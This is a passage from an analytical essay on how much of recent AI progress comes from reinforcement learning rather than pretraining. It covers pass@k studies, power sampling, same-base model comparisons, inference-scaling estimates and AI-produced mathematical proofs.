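| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | Experts, including two who proposed the hypothesis, are examining a disproof and say their involvement is not a certification |
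| Riemann Hypothesis, November | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof |

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) traces the three withdrawals to a sign error in one proof. According to Infobae, Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions one of the manuscripts' claims, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. This follows from the Riemann Hypothesis, which has been proved, so the claim is true whether or not OpenAI's argument for it is sound.

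Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes the mismatch that Hansen's team found in the Navier–Stokes work. The mismatch matters less for the truth of the theorem than for what people can learn from it, because a mathematician who studies the paper may be studying an argument that no software has checked. The Yang–Mills proof is even less accessible. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI has not published the 1,147-page proof and that the five physicists it convened don't claim to fully understand it. The proof also settles only the first half of the Millennium problem.

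### More than repetition, in a favourable field

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat their training text. Nobody had solved the unit-distance problem before May 2026, so no earlier text contained a solution. The weaker claim that models only recombine what people have written may be partly true, but mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known methods, so recombination doesn't distinguish models from people.

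The Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence than the unit-distance result, which has been through human review without a dispute over where its method came from. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same Navier–Stokes problem, and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied this but acknowledged that its full solution followed a similar method.

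It is still uncertain how much new mathematics the models can invent. Tao said in March that people prized the Riemann problem partly because they expected it to require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* explains that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains either. The Yang–Mills proof extends a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the second half of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved that half soon, that would be much stronger evidence of invention.

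This progress supports the route claim but not the sufficiency claim, because the leading models have all had extensive post-training. LeCun can still accept all these theorems without changing his position, because he thinks the method excels on predictable sequences of symbols, and code and mathematics consist of symbols that follow exact rules.

Whether the evidence supports LeCun depends on what "predictable" means. If it means that a model can guess the next symbol from similar texts, research mathematics counts against him, because nobody had written a similar solution. His view fits the evidence well if "predictable" means that fixed rules determine whether each step is valid, since a model can then explore far beyond its training text and still detect its errors. But in that case, the limit comes from a shortage of reliable feedback in other fields, not from predicting symbols as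 such, and developers may be able to supply some of that feedback.

METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, such as driving and using a computer's graphical interface, which is some evidence that the gains aren't confined to code and mathematics. But the time horizons differed greatly between domains, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model that can do a week of programming may therefore still fail at a task in another field that takes a person ten minutes.

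## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

The models behind the gains in code and mathematics had been through extensive post-training, much of it RL. That training may have taught them to solve problems their base models couldn't solve at all, or it may have made them reliably solve problems the base models solved only occasionally. The Interconnects newsletter article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from around the time of GPT-4.5, takes the second view and compares post-training to a Formula 1 team's work during a season. A team starts with a new chassis and engine, then improves the aerodynamics and other systems all year. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. On this view, the base model is the chassis, and post-training draws out performance that was already latent in it.

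Whether RL can teach new abilities matters most for unfamiliar tasks. If it only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, no amount of RL will take the model far beyond what people have written down. If it can also teach new abilities, developers may be able to train models to do things that no text demonstrates, provided there is a way to check the results.

### Counting successes over many attempts

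Researchers usually test the two views with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should solve the same problems once it has enough attempts. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since nobody knows p, researchers run n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

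pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose two of ten attempts are correct and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Using the observed success rate of 20% as p would give 49%, but this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. A model's benchmark score is the average of the estimates for all the problems.

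A model can lead when it has one attempt and fall behind when it has many. In this invented benchmark of two problems, RL has made the model much better at problem A, but it no longer solves problem B:

| | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@14 | 51% | 50% |
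| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

### When the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar crossover in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by RL on mathematics problems. They allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The results were similar for programming and for problems with images, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

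Comparing which problems the models solved before and after RL suggests that RL added little. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming tasks, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

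Some of the successes in mathematics could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer for about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had solved seven of these, and they found a sound chain of thought for five, with one case unclear. The RL-trained model had solved six, four of them with sound reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole test suite.

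The size of the effect depends on how long RL continues. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on a different benchmark, MATH500.

| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
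| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the RL-trained model was practically level with the base model at 256 attempts. Five other RL algorithms all left the model slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500. The RL-trained model fell clearly behind on Omni-MATH only later in training. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had gone through the training set about 29 times. Its single-attempt score on those problems had reached 42.5%, far above its score on new ones. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems, not from RL itself.

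A high pass@256 is also of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. Most users get only one answer, and the RL-trained model was nearly three times as likely as the base model to solve an Omni-MATH problem on the first attempt. But its first-attempt score was about 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts, so RL left much of the base model's ability unused.

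### Twenty steps in a row

ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that with enough training time and novel reasoning tasks, RL finds "genuinely new solution pathways" that the base model lacks. The RL-trained models consistently did better than the base model, including on some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

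Still, a model that fails every attempt at a problem may be able to solve it. ProRL's graphs stop at 256 attempts, and a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time. More attempts would give a more precise estimate of that chance, but no number of failures could prove that it is zero.

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can keep learning as people do, gives an example that shows how little such a failure may mean. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model takes the right step 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing is

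0.1²⁰ = 1 in 100,000,000,000,000,000,000

No developer could afford enough attempts to see it succeed once. If RL raises the chance at each step to 95%, the chance of finishing becomes

0.95²⁰ = 36%

The model could already take every step, so it has learned nothing new at any of them, but a task that was impossible in practice is now routine.

The dispute is partly about whether "ability" means being able to take each step of a task, which the base model could already do, or being able to finish the task, which it could do only after RL. The second meaning is more useful for predicting what a model can do for an employer. The first is more useful for predicting where RL will fail, because making steps more likely doesn't help when the base model never takes a step that the task needs.

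This also limits what the similarity between the models' solutions can show. Yue and colleagues took solutions that an RL-trained model had written for two AIME problems and measured their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low when the base model gives the tokens high probability on average. The values were low, and they took this as evidence that the base model already contained the solutions. But the chance of producing a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which can be tiny even when the perplexity is low. If a solution has 20 steps of 50 tokens each and the base model gives each right step a probability of 10%, the perplexity is only about 1.05, but the chance of the base model writing the whole solution is 1 in 10^20.

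RL couldn't learn the 20-step task directly either, because a group of 16 attempts would almost certainly contain no success to reinforce. It could start with two-step tasks, which the base model finishes 1% of the time, so a group of 16 attempts would include a success about 15% of the time. Once training has made those steps more likely, the model can succeed at longer tasks often enough for RL to learn from them. This ordering from easier to harder tasks is called a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes up the question that Yue and colleagues asked and answers it in favour of RL.

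### Experiments with known pretraining data

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what a commercial base model was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models, with 100 million parameters, from scratch on arithmetic word problems they had generated. (This Yue is Xiang Yue. Yang Yue led the study of base models.) The problems took between two and 20 operations to solve, and an answer counted only if every intermediate step was also correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

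In the first experiment, pretraining included only problems with two to ten operations. The researchers then applied RL to problems from one of several difficulty ranges and measured pass@128. On problems with up to ten operations, RL raised the single-attempt score but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, RL could raise pass@128 by up to 42%. The most reliable gains came from training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, where the base model still succeeded occasionally. Zhang and colleagues call this range the "edge of competence". They suggest that earlier studies disagreed because some used standard mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining already covers well, while others used unfamiliar tasks that left more room for improvement.

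Another experiment tested whether a skill carries over to a new setting, for example from stories about animals in a zoo to stories about teachers in a school. Pretraining covered the first setting thoroughly but included only the simplest problems from the second, which take two operations. RL then trained the model equally on both. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the skill. At 1%, RL worked well even on problems with 20 operations.

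In a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, 1% is 300 billion tokens, and few occupations have produced that much text. But the threshold may depend on the number of examples rather than their share, in which case a large corpus would meet it much more easily. The experiment doesn't show which it depends on.

As in the 20-step example, these results support both sides. When RL teaches a model pretrained on ten-operation problems to solve 14-operation ones, the model gains an ability that pass@128 can detect, but it does so by chaining operations it already knew. The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to large language models, because the models tested were about a ten-thousandth the size of the largest open ones and were not trained on ordinary text.

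### Recovering the gains from the base model

If RL mostly makes good solutions more frequent, another way of choosing the base model's tokens might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with power sampling, which uses no training, example solutions or answer checker. The method raises the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power and rescales, so likely solutions become much more likely.

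Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole solutions, while lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of one token at a time. Suppose a model can start a solution in two ways. It chooses the first start 40% of the time, and this leads to only one solution. It chooses the second 60% of the time, and this leads to two solutions with probabilities of 30% each. A low temperature favours the second start because it is more common. Power sampling with an exponent of 4 gives the first start a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and the second a weight of 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162, so it favours the first, which leads to the single most likely solution.

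No program can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of text, then the program picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program keeps or rejects the new version depending on how likely the model finds it compared with the old one. In their mathematics test, this took about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer normally. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores on a single final answer were:

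| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Model after RL on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling achieved 87% of RL's gain in mathematics, and simply sampling at a low temperature achieved two-thirds. Much of the gain from this RL run therefore came from producing solutions that the base model already favoured more often. Power sampling beat RL on programming, but RL had trained this model only on mathematics. For a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, RL barely improved the mathematics score and lowered the programming score, so power sampling's large lead on that model is mostly due to a poor RL run.

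The RL-trained Qwen model also wrote only about 670 tokens per mathematics problem, up from 600 for the base model. R1-Zero's reasoning grew far longer than that during RL, and Karan and Du don't show that resampling can replace RL that lengthens reasoning so much.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in reasoning models' output into five to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a direction that, when added to the base model's internal values, made it reason in that way. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the software identified the type of reasoning involved and added the matching direction to the base model's internal values.

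For four models trained by RL, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the improvement over the base model, although the software intervened on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Pushing in random directions made the hybrids worse than the base model, so the gains didn't come simply from disturbing it. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning techniques it already has.

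The hybrid still depends on RL, because it consults the RL-trained model at every token. The recovery was also less complete on harder problems, where it matters most. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 94% on the school-level problems of GSM8K, but 60% on MATH500 and 49% on another set of competition problems. The unrecovered part may be something new that RL taught, or something the base model knew that the method failed to trigger. Knowing when to backtrack, like knowing which technique to use, is itself a large part of being good at mathematics.

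For four models that had learned by imitating R1's reasoning, the hybrids recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that distillation installs techniques that the base model lacked, though they accept that their method may work less well on such models. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base model on pass@k at every number of attempts. Both results suggest that imitation can add abilities more easily than RL can, if a better teacher exists. They leave open where the teacher got those abilities, since R1 was built on a much larger base model and also trained with RL.

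A follow-up, *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, October 2026), similarly notes that RL gets no signal from tasks the model never solves, whereas supervised fine-tuning can learn from an expert's solution. But training on an expert's text can damage the model's other abilities if the text is too unlike the model's own writing. The paper's method therefore rewrites the expert's solution a piece at a time, favouring versions to which the model assigns high probability and rejecting any that lose the correct answer or important facts. The paper reports that fine-tuning on these rewritten solutions can rival RL on scientific and mathematical tasks, while often generalising better and forgetting less.

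### Byrnes's case for imitation

Byrnes argued in 2026 that most of language models' abilities still come from imitation (pretraining and supervised fine-tuning). He accepts that RL makes an enormous practical difference. He cites the studies of pass@k, power sampling and hybrids as support, but warns that they are old and didn't use the best models. His main theoretical argument is about how much information each kind of training provides.

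A score that says only whether an attempt passed or failed carries at most one bit. One of Xiaomi's training steps for MiMo-V2.6 has about 25,000 attempts and 3 billion tokens, so pass-or-fail scores would provide at most 25,000 bits. In pretraining, every token provides information. At the loss that the scaling law gives for Chinchilla, 1.94, the true token carries 2.8 bits on average, so 3 billion tokens carry about 8 billion bits. That is more than 300,000 times as many. Most of those bits are unpredictable detail that teaches the model nothing general, but even a small fraction would far exceed what RL provides. Byrnes estimates that if RL used half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. (Toby Ord uses a similar comparison to question how far RL can scale.)

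However, a few bits of information can be more useful than many others. The habit of checking one's work might take about as much information to specify as the name of a village bakery, but only the habit helps with a new problem. Byrnes also counts how many times each stage doubles the chance of completing a task. If imitation raises the chance from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, that is 322 doublings, while RL needs only about ten more to reach 90%. But most of the 322 come from writing coherent text instead of random tokens, which GPT-2 could already do, so this measure would give GPT-2 much of the credit for a modern model's success at repairing software.

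Even a score with one bit of information can cause a large change to the weights, because it determines the direction of the change but not its size. The policy gradient applies an attempt's score to every token the model wrote, so one bit can adjust the probabilities of 100,000 tokens.

Another reply is that companies wouldn't spend so much on RL if it added little. A developer that wants the best model for its budget should move compute from pretraining to RL until the last dollar spent on each brings the same improvement, and Xiaomi's RL may have cost nearly a fifth as much as its pretraining. This is good evidence that additional RL is valuable, but it doesn't contradict Byrnes, who is talking about the total contribution. The first few trillion tokens of pretraining may supply nearly everything that RL depends on, while the next trillion adds less than the same money spent on RL. Companies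 also pay for improvements in tasks their customers care about, and they can target those tasks with RL, whereas pretraining covers everything in the corpus.

Byrnes also cites the fact that people can still read models' chains of thought. Imitating human text produces readable reasoning, whereas a reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to stay readable. If RL had transformed these models, he argues, their reasoning should have drifted much further from ordinary language. But developers sometimes prevent this drift deliberately, as DeepSeek did by rewarding R1 for keeping to one language. A model's computation can also change while its words stay readable, just as a mathematician may reach an insight in an unfamiliar way and write it down in familiar terms. Byrnes allows for this, but argues that RL can't have given a model a whole new body of concepts while its chain of thought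 remains easy to follow.

He measures this against AlphaZero, which went beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours, with no human games to imitate. He thinks RL on language models does nothing comparable, and points out that mathematicians could understand the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture using concepts they already had. His standard is useful but demanding, since most human research also works with existing concepts.

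Byrnes also notes that AI companies still pay for examples for models to imitate, such as experts' written reasoning. This shows that imitation remains worth paying for, but not that it contributes more than RL. He acknowledges that the reported totals for data spending seem to combine these examples with RL environments.

The most serious weakness on both sides is the choice of models. Yue and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Karan and Du tested models with up to about 7 billion. The experiments also used problems with a single answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL might go further if a model could act in an environment over many turns and learn from what happens, as it does in agentic training. Agentic tasks have hundreds of steps, so small improvements at each step should have much larger effects than in a short mathematics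 problem. A direct test would give a frontier base model thousands of attempts at such tasks and compare it with its RL-trained version. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their base models, and the mid-training of open ones now includes agent trajectories, so the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of RL.

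## How much of the recent progress came from agentic training?

We can ask how much RL has improved models without settling whether it adds abilities or brings out existing ones. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing models built on the same base model, because pretraining can't explain the difference between them. But this comparison measures the combined effect of everything the developer changed after pretraining, and agentic training is only part of that.

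### Pairs with one base

A single benchmark would favour whichever skill it tests. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents a composite of nearly 40 benchmarks. The index jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. The scores below come from data that Epoch AI downloaded in September 2026.

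| Earlier model | Later model | Index | Gain | Evidence for a shared base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 133.1 → 139.7 | 6.6 | DeepSeek documents it |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 139.0 → 144.8 | 5.7 | Same model family, size and month |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 140.6 → 146.1 | 5.5 | Epoch AI assumes it in estimating compute |
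| Grok 3, April 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 139.1 → 146.9 | 7.8 | Epoch AI infers it from a slide at Grok 4's launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 128.8 → 142.7 | 13.9 | OpenAI has not disclosed it |

Apart from OpenAI's pair, the gains are between five and eight points. These estimates are rough, since the 90% interval for V3 alone runs from 128.6 to 135.6. They also understate the total effect of post-training, because the earlier model in each pair had already had some. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that DeepSeek even distilled V3 partly from a reasoning model, a version of R1 built on an older base.

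The record score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five to eight points gained by turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model are worth about half a year of progress. That step can't explain two years of progress if it happens only once per base model. Developers must also have improved their base models or kept improving the training that comes after pretraining. DeepSeek kept improving this later training for a while. It released new versions of V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and Epoch AI lists the same pretraining run for these as for the original V3 and R1. The May version of R1 scored 142.0, nearly nine points above the original V3.

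DeepSeek's results provide little evidence about agentic training in the strict sense, because R1 learned mostly from problems with a single answer and couldn't use tools. On METR's older set of tasks, which require tools, R1's time horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18, a difference well within the margin of error.

### What OpenAI built on GPT-4o

OpenAI's models would provide a much longer comparison if Kourabi and Patel are right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base. They conclude that post-training and more RL compute "alone" drove 18 months of OpenAI's gains. The index rose by 21 points in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained at a much larger scale, scored 137.6, only nine points above GPT-4o and below the 142.7 that o1 had reached two months earlier.

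Kourabi and Patel cite no source for their claim about the shared base. OpenAI doesn't say which base each model uses, so in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, AI Futures Project relies on prices and knowledge cutoffs, and considers a shared base very unlikely when the cutoffs differ. According to a comment on *What is o3's base model?*, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all have cutoffs in late 2023. But GPT-4.5 has the same cutoff and had its own pretraining run, so matching cutoffs can't establish a shared base.

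It is less certain that o3 shares GPT-4o's base. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Both could be true if GPT-4.1 is GPT-4o's pretrained network with newer data added in mid-training. A model's knowledge cutoff would then be an unreliable clue to its base, since mid-training can move the cutoff. The Next Web described GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. That fits this account because it implies that neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-5 had a wholly new base, though it doesn't establish which older base they used. A shared base is likely for o1 and plausible for o3 and GPT-5.

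Even if the base model was the same throughout, long reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain. GPT-4.1 doesn't write long chains of thought, yet it scored 137.5 on the index, level with GPT-4.5. If it reuses GPT-4o's pretraining, its gain of nearly nine points over GPT-4o came from other changes, possibly including a good deal of next-token training on newer and better data.

### Twenty times more reinforcement learning

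*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, says that Cursor built this coding agent by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for both models, which allows a same-base comparison. It also gives scores for Composer 2, which has a different base, Kimi K2.5.

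| Model | How it differs | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | First version | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | 20 times more RL on the same base | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Starting point for Composer 2 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | More pretraining on code, then RL | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

The step from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 is probably the best public evidence about agentic training specifically, because the RL consists of coding tasks with tools. Composer 1.5 scored six to nine points higher on each benchmark, but RL wasn't the only difference. When in use, Composer 1.5 also generates thinking tokens, which Cursor calls critical to its intelligence, and summarises its own work when it runs out of context. Cursor doesn't report how it would score without these features.

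Composer 2 gained much more over Kimi K2.5, but the size of the gain depends on the test. It gained 25 points on CursorBench, which uses short, vague requests from Cursor's own engineers that need a median of 181 changed lines. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it gained about nine points when Kimi ran in Cursor's harness. Kimi scored 73.0% in its developer's own setup, almost the same as Composer 2.

Cursor trains its models in the same harness that its customers use, with the same tools, so some of the improvement must come from fitting the model to that software. This helps Cursor's users, but it is not progress in general capability. Extra pretraining on code also contributed to Composer 2, and the published scores don't separate its effect from that of RL.

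### When progress sped up

If reasoning training caused faster progress, the speed-up should have begun when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined straight lines to the record scores and dates the speed-up, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, to 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for that date ends in August, before either model was released. The same method applied to METR's time horizon dates the speed-up to October 2024.

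This seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause, but the method may have produced the early date. Suppose that they caused a sudden jump in September 2024 as well as a faster rise afterwards. Two lines that have to meet can't show a jump, so the best fit will start the steep line too early. Epoch AI has since fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024 they stand at 137.3 and 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, and they rise by 14.2 and 6.4 points a year. Extended backwards, they meet

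4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years earlier

This is early February 2024, so a method that forces the lines to meet could date the change to spring 2024 even if reasoning models caused all of it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight ways of describing the trend by how well each predicted later results. Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three measures: the index, METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score. A fourth measure, based on the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on such conditions. This would be consistent with RL having caused the acceleration on the other three measures, but the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

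Timing alone can't show that RL caused the acceleration, because developers also started using more inference compute and having models write out their reasoning within the same few months. Non-reasoning models also began to improve faster. Their record score rose by just 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by another ten points by the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, but the pattern suggests that something besides long reasoning, perhaps better data, was already speeding up progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which describes the index's method, cautions that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break.

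### Thirty times as many tokens

A reasoning model differs from its predecessor in its weights and in how much it writes. Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), separates the effects of these two changes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with different amounts of thinking. Its scores rise in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of tokens. Ord uses that line to estimate what Claude 3.7 would score if it wrote only as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its presumed base. The difference between their scores at that length is the direct benefit of training, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

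| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had up to 30 times as many tokens. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the same models attributed roughly half of the improvement to training. It credited training with all of the improvement from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without extended thinking, although Claude 3.7 still wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 in that mode. Ord corrects for this difference, so his split is more accurate.

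Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the two models share a base. Ord points out that if Claude 3.7's base was better, the direct benefit of RL would be even smaller. He also finds that the gain from more tokens remains larger when he replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off, as it eventually must because no score can exceed 100%.

The gain from more tokens required both training and inference compute. Claude 3.7 loses most of its advantage when its answers are short, so its weights alone can't explain that advantage. But more tokens help only if a model uses them well, and models such as R1-Zero learned to do that through RL.

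To separate the effect of training from that of longer answers, someone would have to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30 times as many tokens without further training. It might improve a good deal, since small base models recovered much of RL's gain in mathematics through power sampling, which used about nine times as many tokens. Ord's data don't include this test, so they show how much the longer answers added after training, but not how much they would have added without it.

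It makes sense to credit RL with much of the gain from longer answers when explaining where the ability came from, since the training made them productive. Ord's split is more useful for predicting costs, because a developer pays for training once, whereas an answer with 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much every time. An agent that has learned to work on a bug for an hour instead of stopping after two minutes also costs more each time it does so.

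### Data, harnesses and teachers

Better data is a serious alternative explanation for recent progress because it can improve a model at any stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists distillation and proprietary data from experts among the improvements with important effects. A model can learn from an expert's worked solution through ordinary fine-tuning, without RL. Distillation is harder to classify because the student model is trained only on next-token prediction but copies abilities that its teacher may have gained through RL.

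Changing the harness can affect a score as much as using a new model does. Kimi K2.5's two results on SWE-bench Multilingual differ by about eight points with the same weights, and changing the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A comparison of two products released a year apart includes many harness changes. Part of the gain from these changes also depends on training, because a model has to know how to use a search tool or a summary before providing one helps.

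The index reduces some of these problems by averaging over many tests, but its points are not fixed units of ability. *General capability*, a forum essay, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. So seven-point gains on a weak base and a strong base may not be equal achievements.

### Why the shares don't add up

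Dividing the credit would be difficult even with perfect data, because the causes can strengthen each other. In this invented example, a developer improves both the base model and the RL, and measures how many tasks each combination solves:

| | Without the new RL | With the new RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 10% | 30% |
| Better base | 20% | 70% |

The two improvements together add 60 points. If the developer introduces RL first, RL adds 20 points and the better base adds 40. If the better base comes first, it adds 10 points and RL adds 50. RL's share of the improvement is therefore one-third or five-sixths, depending on the order.

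The finished model would lose 50 points without RL and 40 without the better base. Those losses add up to 90 points, more than the total gain of 60, so they can't be used to divide the credit. Averaging RL's contribution over the two orders credits it with 35 points, but this is a rule for sharing credit and doesn't show what caused the improvement. RL's share also depends on the scale. Measured in log-odds, which stretch differences near 0% and 100%, it would range from 44% to 73% across the two orders.

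We have good reason to expect such an interaction in real training, because a base model that occasionally succeeds on more tasks gives RL more successes to reinforce. Cursor tested part of this by giving three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then the same fine-tuning and RL. The copies with lower loss before RL earned higher rewards after it, which shows that a better base still matters after RL. To show that RL also adds more to a better base, Cursor would have to report how much each copy improved during RL.

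For the same reason, Ord's calculation lacks a result for the old model with long answers. It includes only the old model with short answers and the new model with both short and long ones. The missing result would let us calculate how much of the improvement on each benchmark came from the interaction between training and longer answers.

### Separate answers for 2025 and 2026

RL and the longer reasoning it made useful were probably the largest source of progress on the index's benchmarks from late 2024 to the end of 2025. For a rough estimate, we can extend the trend line for non-reasoning models to January 2026, where it reaches 140.9, compared with 155.8 for the reasoning line. Measured from the non-reasoning line's value in September 2024, the frontier rose about 23 points by January 2026. The older trend would have produced eight of those points, and the other 15, nearly two-thirds,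 came with reasoning models.

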